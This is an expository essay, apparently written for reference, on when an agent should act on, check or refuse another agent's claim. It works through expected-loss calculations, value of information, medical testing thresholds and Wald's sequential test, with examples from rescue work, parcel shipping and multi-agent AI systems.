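# Trusting or checking another agent's claim when a mistake can be fatal

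## The choice between acting on a claim, checking it and refusing it

An agent, meaning any person, organisation or program that takes in information and makes choices, often has to decide what to do with another agent's claim. For example, a rescuer in a collapsed building may hear a teammate call back that the passage ahead is clear. The rescuer can go through on the teammate's word, which may be fatal if the passage is not clear. Looking first takes time that the people trapped further in may not have. Going round by another route avoids the passage but takes even longer.

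A shipowner with a builder's assurance about a hull is in the same position, and so is a program that receives a figure from another program. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, treats all these cases alike, by comparing the expected loss from each option.

Trusting a claim here means acting on it without checking it. This makes trust a choice, whatever the agent feels. A frightened rescuer who acts on a teammate's word without looking has trusted the teammate. Liking the teammate does not count as trust if the rescuer checks anyway. Experimental economists likewise measure trust by how much people risk on each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies this measure to language models, which spend resources to check their partners' work in a survival game. Checking, or verifying, means spending resources to get evidence on whether the claim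 is true. Refusing, or abstaining, means declining to act on the claim and accepting a known loss for doing so.

Five quantities describe the choice. The rescuer's figures here are invented, and the costs are in minutes of lost search time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Rescuer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the claim is false | 0.1 |
| L | loss from acting on a false claim | 1,000 |
| K | cost of refusing (going round) | 60 |
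| c | cost of one check (looking first) | 5 |
| r | reliability of a check: the probability that it reports correctly | 0.9 |

Counting a death as 1,000 minutes is crude. Whoever does the calculation has to choose some number, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Death is also a loss that ends the rescuer's part in all later decisions. The chance of such a loss is a mortal risk, and it can't always be treated like the chance of a large bill.

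### Expected loss and Bayes' rule

The expected loss of an option is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A rescuer who trusts the claim loses L with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is p × L, or 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 minutes. A rescuer who goes round loses K = 60 minutes whether the teammate was right or wrong. If those were the only options, the rescuer should go round, even though the teammate has a 90% chance of being right.

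A look helps by changing p, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to see by counting. Imagine 1,000 passages that a teammate has declared clear, of which 900 really are clear and 100 are not. The look is right nine times in ten in either case. Among the 900 clear passages it gives 810 reports of "clear" and 90 false alarms. Among the 100 dangerous ones it gives 90 correct warnings and 10 mistaken reports of "clear". That makes 820 reports of "clear" in all, and only 10 of them are wrong, so after such a report the probability that the claim is false falls from 10% to about 1.2%. In symbols, the new value is

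p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r).

After a warning the count is 90 dangerous passages out of 180, and the probability that the claim is false rises to 50%.

If the report is "clear", the expected loss of going through is now about 12 minutes, compared with 60 for going round, so the rescuer goes through. If the report is a warning, the expected loss of going through is 500 minutes, so the rescuer goes round. Because the report changes the decision, a look can be worth the time it takes, up to a threshold that depends on the other quantities. This calculation assumes that errors in the look and errors by the teammate are independent. If the same dust would fool both, a second report of "clear" is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

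Premature trust is acting on a claim when checking or refusing it had a lower expected loss. At the figures above, a rescuer who walks straight through makes this error, yet nine times in ten comes out unharmed and an hour ahead of the colleague who went round, so experience is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. Excessive verification is checking a claim when the loss from checking exceeds the loss the check is expected to prevent. Suppose engineers surveyed the building that morning, so that p is only 1 in 10,000. Trusting then has an expected loss of a tenth of a minute. Even a flawless look could save no more than that, and it would keep whoever is inside waiting five minutes longer.

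An agent that avoids both errors shows calibrated reliance, which means that it trusts, checks or refuses a claim so as to minimise expected total loss given its evidence. Chu and Huang (2026) use this standard to grade language models in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* They point out that an agent may need to check a reliable partner if an error would be severe enough, and may have no reason to check an unreliable one if no result could change the decision.

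### Clifford and James

The English mathematician William Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that luck does not excuse an unchecked claim. In his example, a shipowner is about to send out a shipload of emigrants. He knows that the vessel is old and was never very well built, and he suspects that she needs an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts, watches her leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and just as guilty had she arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, classes this as a moralised form of evidentialism, the view that belief should go with the evidence. The loss L fell on the passengers,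 so a calculation that counted only the insured owner's money might well have favoured sailing. Clifford's rule still allows people to rely on others. He accepts another person's statement when there is reasonable ground to think that the speaker knows the matter and is being truthful, and he adds that it is often a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in 1896. In *The Will to Believe*, he argues that knowing the truth and avoiding error are "two separable laws", since a person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. He compares Clifford, who puts avoiding error first, to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James grants that in science, and in most human affairs, people can wait for evidence. He disagrees with Clifford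 about choices that are momentous, that nobody can put off, and that the evidence cannot settle. He closes with an image from the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, of travellers on a mountain pass in a snowstorm who will freeze if they stand still and fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path. The rescuer is better off than these travellers because he or she can check before acting. When more evidence can be gathered, much of the dispute is about how much harm each error would do. Someone still has to estimate that harm, and a person who sets L at 10,000 rather than 1,000 has moved towards Clifford. James also raises a case that the calculation above leaves out, in which the act of trusting changes p. A few robbers can loot a whole train because no passenger trusts the others to resist too; if each did, the resistance would succeed.

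### Over-reliance and disuse of automation

Psychologists who studied people working with machines found errors in both directions. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation misuse, and neglect or under-use of it disuse. They wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the danger is. In the count of passages, half of all warnings were false even though the look was right nine times in ten. If only 1 passage in 100 had been dangerous, eleven warnings in twelve would have been false, and a rescuer who met a run of false warnings might well start ignoring them all.

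*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, restates disuse and misuse as departures from a rational choice. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would do so. The report opens with the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons. They chose the first, which was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and soon afterwards hit a mountain.

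The same report compares two sets of experiments in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. In one set, participants saw a computer's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues read as misuse, or relying on the computer too much. In the other set, participants answered before seeing the computer's answer, then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own, which suggests they relied on it too little. The order of the answers may not fully explain the difference, since the first design asked for a judgement on each picture and the second for a single choice between self and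 machine.

### Claims between AI agents

In these studies a person always made the final choice, but developers now build systems in which several AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) work together, and one agent's output becomes another's input. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal proofs are unusually easy to check because a program can verify each step with little computation and almost no errors. Few of the claims that agents pass to one another can be checked so easily and reliably.

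People often review agents' work only lightly. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent tend to let it act without approving each step, though they also interrupt it more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of the company's own study. At OpenAI, a team that began with three engineers had agents write an entire software product, about a million lines of code in five months. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that people may review code changes but do not have to, and that agents do almost all the reviewing of other agents' work. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the symbols above, L is small and the delay in c is large, so trusting is often right. Lopopolo concedes that the policy would be irresponsible where agents produced less. It would also be wrong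 for the rescuer, who cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that exchanges between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well.

An unchecked claim can also become harder to check as agents pass it along. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents for financial reports: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, each of which saw only the text from the one before. In their example, a false cost figure for Boeing enters the chain, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer, with no source documents to consult, approves the reasoning. For the experiment, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false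 figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that they used as an auditor without access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of them at that point but 50.9% in the final report.

A receiver may follow a wrong claim even when it already has the evidence that a check would provide. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave receiving models questions with relevant evidence, and compared their answers with and without a message from another model. Across five sets of tasks and five receiving models, the message turned 297 of the 2,667 answers that receivers got right alone into wrong ones (11%). The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of task and model. Of the 82 reversals the researchers audited, 77 repeated the sender's specific mistake. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference on the question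 set large enough to test it properly, and an instruction to put the evidence first did not reduce the problem. Ignoring all messages would not be a good solution, because they often supplied answers that the receiver could not find alone. Where the sender was right, removing the message lowered the receiver's accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points.

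## When a single check is worth its price

An agent that should neither accept every message nor ignore them all needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. If it can make a single check, it must compare three plans: trust the claim, refuse it, or check it first and act on the result. Without a check, the agent should trust the claim when the expected loss from trusting, p × L, is less than the loss from refusing, K, and refuse it when the expected loss is greater.

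If the rescuer looks first, the look gives a report of "clear" 82% of the time, and going through then has an expected loss of 12.2 minutes. The other 18% of the time it gives a warning, and the rescuer goes round, which takes 60 minutes. The average is 0.82 × 12.2 + 0.18 × 60 = 20.8 minutes. Adding 5 minutes for the look itself brings the expected loss to 25.8 minutes, compared with 60 for going round without looking and 100 for walking straight in.

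In symbols, let π be the probability that the check confirms the claim, p⁺ the probability that the claim is false after a confirmation, and p⁻ the same probability after a warning. The expected cost of checking first is

c + π × min(p⁺ × L, K) + (1 − π) × min(p⁻ × L, K),

where "min" means the smaller of the two. The agent should check when this total is below min(p × L, K), the cost of the better option without a check.

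### Why only a change of decision counts

Not counting the 5 minutes it takes, the look lowers the rescuer's expected loss from 60 minutes to 20.8. The difference, 39.2 minutes, is the value of information, the most time the rescuer should be willing to spend looking. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where he asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid in advance.

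All 39.2 minutes come from reports of "clear". Without a look, the rescuer would go round, so a warning saves no time. A report of "clear" sends the rescuer through instead, which saves 47.8 minutes. If the rescuer would do the same thing after either report, the look would be worth nothing, however much the rescuer learned from it.

Doctors often meet such checks. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes a patient with chest pain typical of angina and a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the chance to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a 76% chance, or even a much lower one, so the test can't affect whether they treat.

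Looking at a passage doesn't make it safer, but it lets the rescuer go round after a warning, or through after a report of "clear". Scoring a check by how far it lowers the risk of one fixed action leaves out this benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that this score is always zero if the check takes no time or resources, and negative otherwise, so a program that checked only when the score was positive would never check anything. In the rescuer's case, going through has an expected loss of 100 minutes before the look. Afterwards, the expected loss is 12.2 minutes with probability 0.82 and 500 minutes with probability 0.18, which again averages 100. The average stays the same because, under Bayes' rule, the possible later beliefs always average out to the earlier one.

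A weak check can be worthless too, even when it is free. Suppose dust makes the rescuer's look right only six times in ten. A report of "clear" lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6.9%, but going through still has an expected loss of 69 minutes, compared with 60 for going round, so the rescuer would go round after either report. With these figures, a look is worth nothing until its reliability passes about 63.5%. Each percentage point above that adds about a minute and a half to its value.

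*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces this observation to Radner and Stiglitz (1984): when one option is clearly best, information that barely moves the belief has no value. Whitmeyer adds that the result depends on how one measures an amount of information and who chooses its form. If the decision-maker gets the most useful form of each amount, even a small amount has some value. For example, a glimpse that usually reveals nothing but occasionally proves the passage clear is worth something to the rescuer, however rarely it succeeds. So an agent that can do only a little checking may do better with a test that is occasionally decisive than with one that always shifts its opinion slightly.

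### Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds

Medicine has used this rule for decades, though doctors usually vary the probability and hold the stakes fixed. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. They derive two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two.

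To translate this, suppose a colleague has told the doctor that the patient is healthy. Withholding treatment means trusting the colleague. Treating means refusing the claim, at the known cost of the drug and its side effects, which is K. The probability of disease is p, and L is the harm from leaving the disease untreated. (If the colleague had said that the patient was ill, trusting would mean treating, and the zones would change places.)

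When no test is available there is a single threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. If treatment costs K whether or not the patient is ill, then H is K, B is L − K, and the formula reduces to K / L. For the rescuer that is 6%. A check splits this threshold into two:

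- trust below p = (c + (1 − r) × K) / (r × L − (2r − 1) × K)
- refuse above p = (r × K − c) / ((1 − r) × L + (2r − 1) × K)

With the rescuer's figures, these thresholds are 1.3% and 33%. The rescuer should go straight through if they think the teammate has less than a 1.3% chance of being wrong, go round without looking if they think the chance is above 33%, and look if it is in between.

The longer the check takes, the more the middle zone narrows from both sides. If the check took no time, the zone would run from 0.7% to 36%, and if it took 45 minutes, the zone would close. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, call the point at which the zone closes the maximal test cost. They calculated the thresholds for feverish patients at rural clinics in Burkina Faso, where the guidelines told nurses to test everyone. They estimated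 that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five who have it, but only 0.14% of older patients. The table compares each group's probability of malaria with the two thresholds, counting deaths but not money.

| Patient and season | Probability of malaria | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, dry | 3.2% | 0.08% | 3.1% | treat without testing |
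| Under five, rainy | 63% | 0.2% | 3.2% | treat without testing |
| Five or over, dry | 1.7% | 1.8% | 89.9% | neither test nor treat |
| Five or over, rainy | 25.1% | 3% | 60.9% | test |

The test is worth doing in only one of the four groups. Two of the results depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too small for the estimates to support, but the rainy-season results are clear. When Bisoffi and colleagues included costs and valued a death averted at 3,150 euros, the test was no longer worth doing in any group. For older patients in the rainy season, it was worth at most 0.64 euros, but it cost 0.71. Placing a higher value on a life could easily have reversed that result.

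Doctors' own thresholds can be far above calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of when doctors would treat a patient for tuberculosis. Most doctors said they would not treat unless the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. One possible reason is that doctors would feel worse about a death from an unnecessary drug than about one from a disease they had left untreated. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the workers gave intuitively. In a study of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including regret and cost did not raise the calculated threshold, so regret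 is at best part of the explanation. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the gap arises when doctors combine the factors, since thresholds calculated from the doctors' own estimates were close to those calculated from published figures. If so, people who know p, L and K quite well may still choose badly unless they do the calculation.

The same pair of thresholds applies to the output of a language model. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, consider a system that gives each answer an easily computed score between 0 and 1, then accepts the answer, rejects it, or sends it for a strong check such as inspection by a person. They assume that the score is calibrated, meaning that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct, for example. The score is then 1 − p, and they prove that the best policy is to reject answers with low scores, accept those with high scores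 and send the rest for the strong check. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, because a scorer that gave every answer the model's average success rate would be calibrated but could not tell good answers from bad ones. The system reduces the number of strong checks only if many scores are close to 0 or 1, a property they call sharpness.

### From trust to checking to refusal

Wang and colleagues hold p fixed and vary the stakes. In their example, an AI agent is about to send something to a customer's address that it stored in memory sixty days ago. For routine printed documents, confirming the address is more trouble than a mistake would be, but for a valuable item the agent should confirm first and decline to ship if it can't. The evidence about the address is the same in both cases, so a score based only on the memory, such as its age or the agent's confidence in it, isn't enough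 to decide whether to check. Neither is a partner's general reputation for honesty, which bears on p but not on L.

Their main theoretical result covers a single check that is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. As L rises with everything else fixed, the best choice moves from trusting to checking to refusing without a check. If the check costs too much, the best choice moves straight from trusting to refusing. Wang and colleagues built the idea into a program called AMV-Guard, which decides whether an agent should check its memories before it acts.

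Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stored address is wrong (p = 0.1). Declining to ship costs 10 dollars (K), and looking the address up in a second database costs 1 dollar (c) and gives the right answer 90% of the time (r = 0.9). L is the value of the parcel, which is lost if it goes to the wrong address. The table gives the expected cost of each plan in dollars.

| Parcel's value (L) | Trust | Refuse | Check first | Cheapest plan |
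|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | trust |
| 25 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 3.05 | trust |
| 50 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 3.30 | check |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.80 | check |
| 500 | 50.00 | 10.00 | 7.80 | check |
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 | refuse |

As in the rescuer's case, a confirmation lowers the chance of error to 1.2% and a warning raises it to 50%. If the parcel is worth less than 20 dollars, the agent should ship it even after a warning, because the expected loss, half the parcel's value, is less than the 10 dollars it costs to refuse. The check is then worth nothing, because it can't change the decision. Above 20 dollars, the agent should refuse after a warning. The expected cost of checking first is then 1 dollar for the check, 1.80 for refusals after warnings (18% of 10 dollars), and 1% of L for cases where the check confirms a wrong address. This total, 2.80 + 0.01 × L,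 is less than the cost of trusting, 0.1 × L, when L is more than about 31 dollars. It reaches 10 dollars, the cost of refusing, when L is 720.

So the agent should trust the address for parcels worth less than about 31 dollars, check it for those worth up to 720, and refuse to ship anything more valuable. It has no reason to pay for a check on the most valuable parcels, because it would refuse to ship them even if the check confirmed the address. For a 1,000-dollar parcel, the roughly 1.2% chance of loss that remains after a confirmation is an expected loss of 12.20 dollars, which is more than refusing costs.

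The rescuer has the same kind of limit, at about 4,420 minutes. Someone who counts a death as 10,000 minutes should go round without looking, because a look that is wrong one time in ten would still leave too much risk in taking the passage.

A perfect check has no such limit. It costs 1 dollar, and one time in ten it leads to a refusal that costs 10, so checking first costs 2 dollars on average, whatever the parcel is worth. The agent should therefore trust the address if the parcel is worth less than 20 dollars and check it if the parcel is worth more. Wang and colleagues show that this rule holds as long as the check's cost, c, is below (1 − p) × K. Here that is 9 dollars, which is what the check saves on average by avoiding an unnecessary refusal nine times in ten.

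Between these cases, the upper limit depends heavily on the check's error rate.

| Reliability of the check (r) | Trust below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 63 | 187 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 720 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 7,920 |
| 1 | 20 | no limit |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% lets the agent handle parcels worth eleven times as much, but it hardly changes which low-value parcels are worth checking. Better checks therefore matter most to agents that face large losses.

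### Why higher stakes do not always mean more checking

In the shipping example, a check becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows, but only up to a point. Before subtracting its price, the check is worth nothing for a 20-dollar parcel, 2.70 dollars for a 50-dollar parcel and 7.20 dollars for a 100-dollar parcel. Its value peaks where trusting and refusing cost the same, then falls to 3.20 dollars for a 500-dollar parcel and to nothing at 820 dollars. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that, in general, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they already prefer one. Raising L first brings the agent closer to indifference, then moves it towards a firm preference for refusing.

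In a 2017 study described in the tuberculosis review, Boyles and colleagues asked doctors what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and varying probabilities of tuberculosis. They calculated the testing and treatment thresholds from the answers and the accuracy of a standard test. For a stable patient in hospital with a 5% probability of tuberculosis, the doctor neither tests nor treats, because the testing threshold is 8.2%. For an unstable patient in hospital with the same probability, the thresholds are 0.08% and 23%, so the doctor tests. For an unstable patient with a 5% probability who may have tuberculous meningitis, both thresholds are 0%, so the doctor treats at once. As the danger grows, the doctor goes from trusting that the patient doesn't have the disease, to checking, to refusing to rely on that assumption. The thresholds come from the doctors' own choices, so they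 don't prove that those choices are best.

The decline in checking also depends on K staying fixed while L grows, but the two often grow together. A customer waiting for a 1,000-dollar parcel may well lose more from a refusal than one waiting for a leaflet. If refusing to ship that parcel cost 100 dollars instead of 10, checking first would cost 29 dollars on average, while trusting and refusing would each cost 100. If K and L both double, so does the value of the check before subtracting its price. The common saying is therefore sound when K and L grow together, but it fails when L grows and K stays small, and an agent should then usually refuse without checking.

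### What the rule assumes

The agent has to know p. Suppose it believes that p is 0.1 and checks the address for a 500-dollar parcel, expecting a cost of 7.80 dollars. If p is actually 0.3, checking costs 19.40 dollars on average, while refusing would have cost 10. Kiyani and colleagues also assume that p is known in their proof. The algorithm they recommend in practice doesn't need this assumption, partly because it randomly sends a few confidently scored answers for strong checking.

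The agent also has to know r, which may be difficult. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists thirteen studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer. Depending on the study, the scans caught 29% to 95% of true cases and raised false alarms for 2% to 54% of patients whose cancer had not spread. Suppose the agent believes that the address check is right nine times in ten, but it is right only eight times in ten. Checking the address for the 500-dollar parcel and shipping it after a confirmation then costs 13.60 dollars on average, while refusing would have cost 10. Accuracy may also vary with the case, since a test may miss early disease that it would catch at a later stage. A single figure for r also doesn't distinguish missing a false claim from raising a false alarm, which is why doctors measure the two separately.

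The rule applies when the agent can make only one check before deciding. If more checks are available, a check that has no value by itself may be worth making as the first of two, because two confirmations may justify an action that one would not.

Finally, the rule assumes that p stays the same whatever the receiver's policy is. This is true of an address in a database, which doesn't become less accurate because an agent has stopped checking it. But a teammate may take less care before calling "clear" if they know the rescuer always looks, and more if they know the rescuer never does. In that case, p depends partly on the policy, so the receiver can't work out the best policy by treating p as fixed.

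## How many checks to make before acting, when time is short

A rescuer who counts a death as equal to 10,000 minutes of delay should go round without looking if only one look is possible. But the rescuer may be able to get a second report, perhaps from a camera on a pole, and then a third. Each report takes time, so the rescuer needs a stopping rule, which determines after each report whether to check again or decide. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* requires the choice to stop to depend only on the observations so far.

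### Wald's sequential test

The theory of stopping rules began with weapons testing. During the Second World War, a trial of new ordnance could take thousands of rounds. A senior officer told W. Allen Wallis, who ran the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often see the answer much sooner, and asked for a mechanical rule for ending trials early. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what followed. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress, then decided they needed a better mathematician and took the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald phoned the next day to say the idea was logical, but he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say they were more powerful and he knew how to construct them.

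Before Wald's method, some inspectors took a second sample when the first was inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the method to other statisticians. An agent using it compares two hypotheses, here that a claim is false and that it is true, and reconsiders its decision after every observation. After each report, the agent computes the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of all the reports so far if the claim is false, divided by their probability if it is true. When checks are independent and right nine times in ten, each warning multiplies λ by 9 and each confirmation divides it by 9. A warning and a confirmation cancel out, so the agent only has to track the number of warnings minus the number of confirmations.

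The agent chooses a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B before it starts. It accepts the claim once λ falls to A, rejects it once λ rises to B, and checks again while λ is in between. This is the sequential probability ratio test. Let α be the probability of rejecting a true claim, and β the probability of accepting a false one. To get chosen values of α and β, the agent sets

A ≈ β / (1 − α) and B ≈ (1 − β) / α.

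Any series of reports that brings λ exactly to A is A times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Adding up the probabilities of all such series gives β = A × (1 − α), and the same argument at the other boundary gives 1 − β = B × α. These formulas are approximate because the last report usually carries λ past the boundary. For example, an agent that will tolerate α = 5% and β = 1% should set A at about 0.0105 and B at about 19.8. Two net confirmations bring λ down to only 1/81, or 0.0123, so the agent needs a third to accept the claim. It needs two net warnings to reject it. Both final steps overshoot, so the actual error rates are only about 1.2% for α and 0.14% for β.

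Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In many cases, the sequential test needs at least 50% fewer observations on average than the best test that fixes the number in advance, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. The theorem covers only a choice between two exact hypotheses. If a shell's true failure rate is between the two rates under test, the sequential test may take longer on average than the fixed one, because the evidence doesn't consistently favor either rate.

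### Stopping when another check costs more than it saves

Wald's test leaves open which error rates to accept. An agent that knows p, L, K and c can work this out, because it can compare the cost of another check with the errors the check would prevent. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, solved this problem for a general choice between acting now and paying for another observation. For a claim that the agent can trust, check or refuse, let V(p) be the lowest expected cost that it can achieve from its current belief p. Then

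V(p) = min( p × L, K, c + π × V(p⁺) + (1 − π) × V(p⁻) ).

The three terms are the losses from trusting now, refusing now, and making another check. As with a single check, π is the probability of a confirmation, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the beliefs after a confirmation and a warning. But V now also appears on the right, because after another check the agent faces the same choice with its new belief. One can solve the equation by starting with an agent that has no checks left, then working backwards to one with a single check left, then two, until the answers stop changing.

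Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a series of choices in which the agent can't see the state directly. The hidden state is whether the claim is true, which checking doesn't change, but each report changes the agent's belief about it. The current value of p contains everything the agent needs from the earlier reports, so it can forget their order.

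QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that the solution again has two thresholds on p, with checking worthwhile only between them. Because p rises and falls with λ, these correspond to two thresholds on λ, so the best policy is a form of Wald's test. Wald and Wolfowitz showed the converse, that every test of Wald's kind is the best policy for some set of losses and checking costs. Roughly speaking, this means no rival test with the same error rates can need fewer checks on average, because it would then have a lower expected cost than the best policy.

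The best policy may still be wrong quite often. In QuantEcon's example, the penalty is 25 for a wrong decision and 1.25 for each observation. The decision-maker stops observing once the probability of one hypothesis falls below about 26% or rises above about 79%. In 500 simulated runs, all with the same hypothesis true, it averaged 2.82 observations and was right 80% of the time. When QuantEcon doubled the penalty for each observation, the decision-maker made fewer observations and more mistakes.

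If an agent counts every report, its reason for stopping makes no difference to what it should believe. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) draws this conclusion from the 1949 work. The agent therefore can't rely on justifying any decision it likes by checking until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose it keeps checking a false claim until it has three more confirmations than warnings. If each check is right nine times in ten, its chance of ever succeeding is only 1 in 729, even with unlimited checks. It could easily mislead itself if it threw away the warnings.

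### A parcel worth 10,000 dollars

The shipping example shows how much repeated checks can save. The stored address again has a 10% chance of being wrong, refusing to ship costs $10, and a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time. The parcel is now worth $10,000, and the agent can consult any number of independent databases.

After one confirmation, the expected loss from shipping is 122 dollars. After two it is 13.70 dollars, still more than the cost of refusing, and after three it is 1.52 dollars. So suppose the agent ships once confirmations outnumber warnings by three, and refuses once warnings outnumber confirmations by one. The boundaries on λ are then 1/729 and 9, and Wald's formulas are exact because λ always lands exactly on a boundary. The agent refuses to ship to 11.1% of correct addresses and ships to 0.12% of wrong ones.

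The average number of checks follows from how fast the evidence accumulates. If the address is right, the agent finishes three confirmations ahead 88.9% of the time and one warning ahead otherwise, for an average of 2.56 net confirmations. Each check adds 0.8 on average (0.9 − 0.1), so the agent needs 2.56 / 0.8 = 3.20 checks. If the address is wrong, the same calculation gives 1.24. The expected cost then has three parts:

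- checks: 0.9 × 3.20 + 0.1 × 1.24 = 3.00 dollars
- refusals: (0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 0.999) × 10 = 2.00 dollars
- parcels sent to a wrong address: 0.1 × 0.00122 × 10,000 = 1.22 dollars

The total is about 6.2 dollars, compared with 10 for refusing at once. Under the same rule, the rescuer would lose about 28 minutes, compared with 60 for going round.

This rule stops checking too early. When warnings are one ahead, the address has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the rule has the agent refuse at a cost of 10 dollars. Another check would cost 1 dollar and half the time would return the agent to its starting point, where the expected cost is 6.22 dollars. Checking again therefore has an expected cost of 9.11 dollars, which is less than refusing. The agent should also check again when confirmations are three ahead, though that saves only about 9 cents. The best rule, found by solving the equation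 for V, is to ship at four net confirmations and refuse at two net warnings.

| Plan | Average number of checks | Expected cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 0 | 10.00 |
| Make one check | 1 | 11.00 |
| Buy five checks together, ship if at least four confirm | 5 | 7.19 |
| Ship at three net confirmations, refuse at one net warning | 3.00 | 6.22 |
| Ship at four net confirmations, refuse at two net warnings | 4.67 | 5.93 |

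If the agent has to choose the number of checks in advance, five is best. Buying them one at a time is cheaper because the agent can stop early when the reports agree and continue when they don't. Most of the saving over refusing comes from checking repeatedly, and finding the exact boundaries saves only another 29 cents. An error in r matters more, because if each check were right only eight times in ten, the last rule in the table would cost 10.99 dollars, which is more than refusing would.

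### Checks that share a source

All these figures assume that the databases make errors independently. Suppose they all copy the same record, and the agent doesn't know it. The first database confirms the address 82% of the time, and the next two repeat its answer. An agent that ships at three net confirmations now pays for three reports but gets evidence from only one, and it sends the parcel with a 1.2% chance of error instead of 0.015%. The expected cost of the rule rises from 6.2 dollars to about 104 dollars. Even a 4% chance that the databases are copies makes refusing at once the better choice.

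Wald's test can still handle reports that depend on one another. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the inequalities behind the error formulas still hold, although the formulas for the average number of observations don't. But to compute λ correctly, the agent has to know how the reports depend on each other. A second report from a copy should leave λ unchanged, so an agent that divides by 9 again is using the wrong ratio. An agent should therefore find out where a source gets its information before consulting it. A slightly less accurate source with its own records may be much more useful than an accurate one that has copied the first.

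### Checks that pay only together

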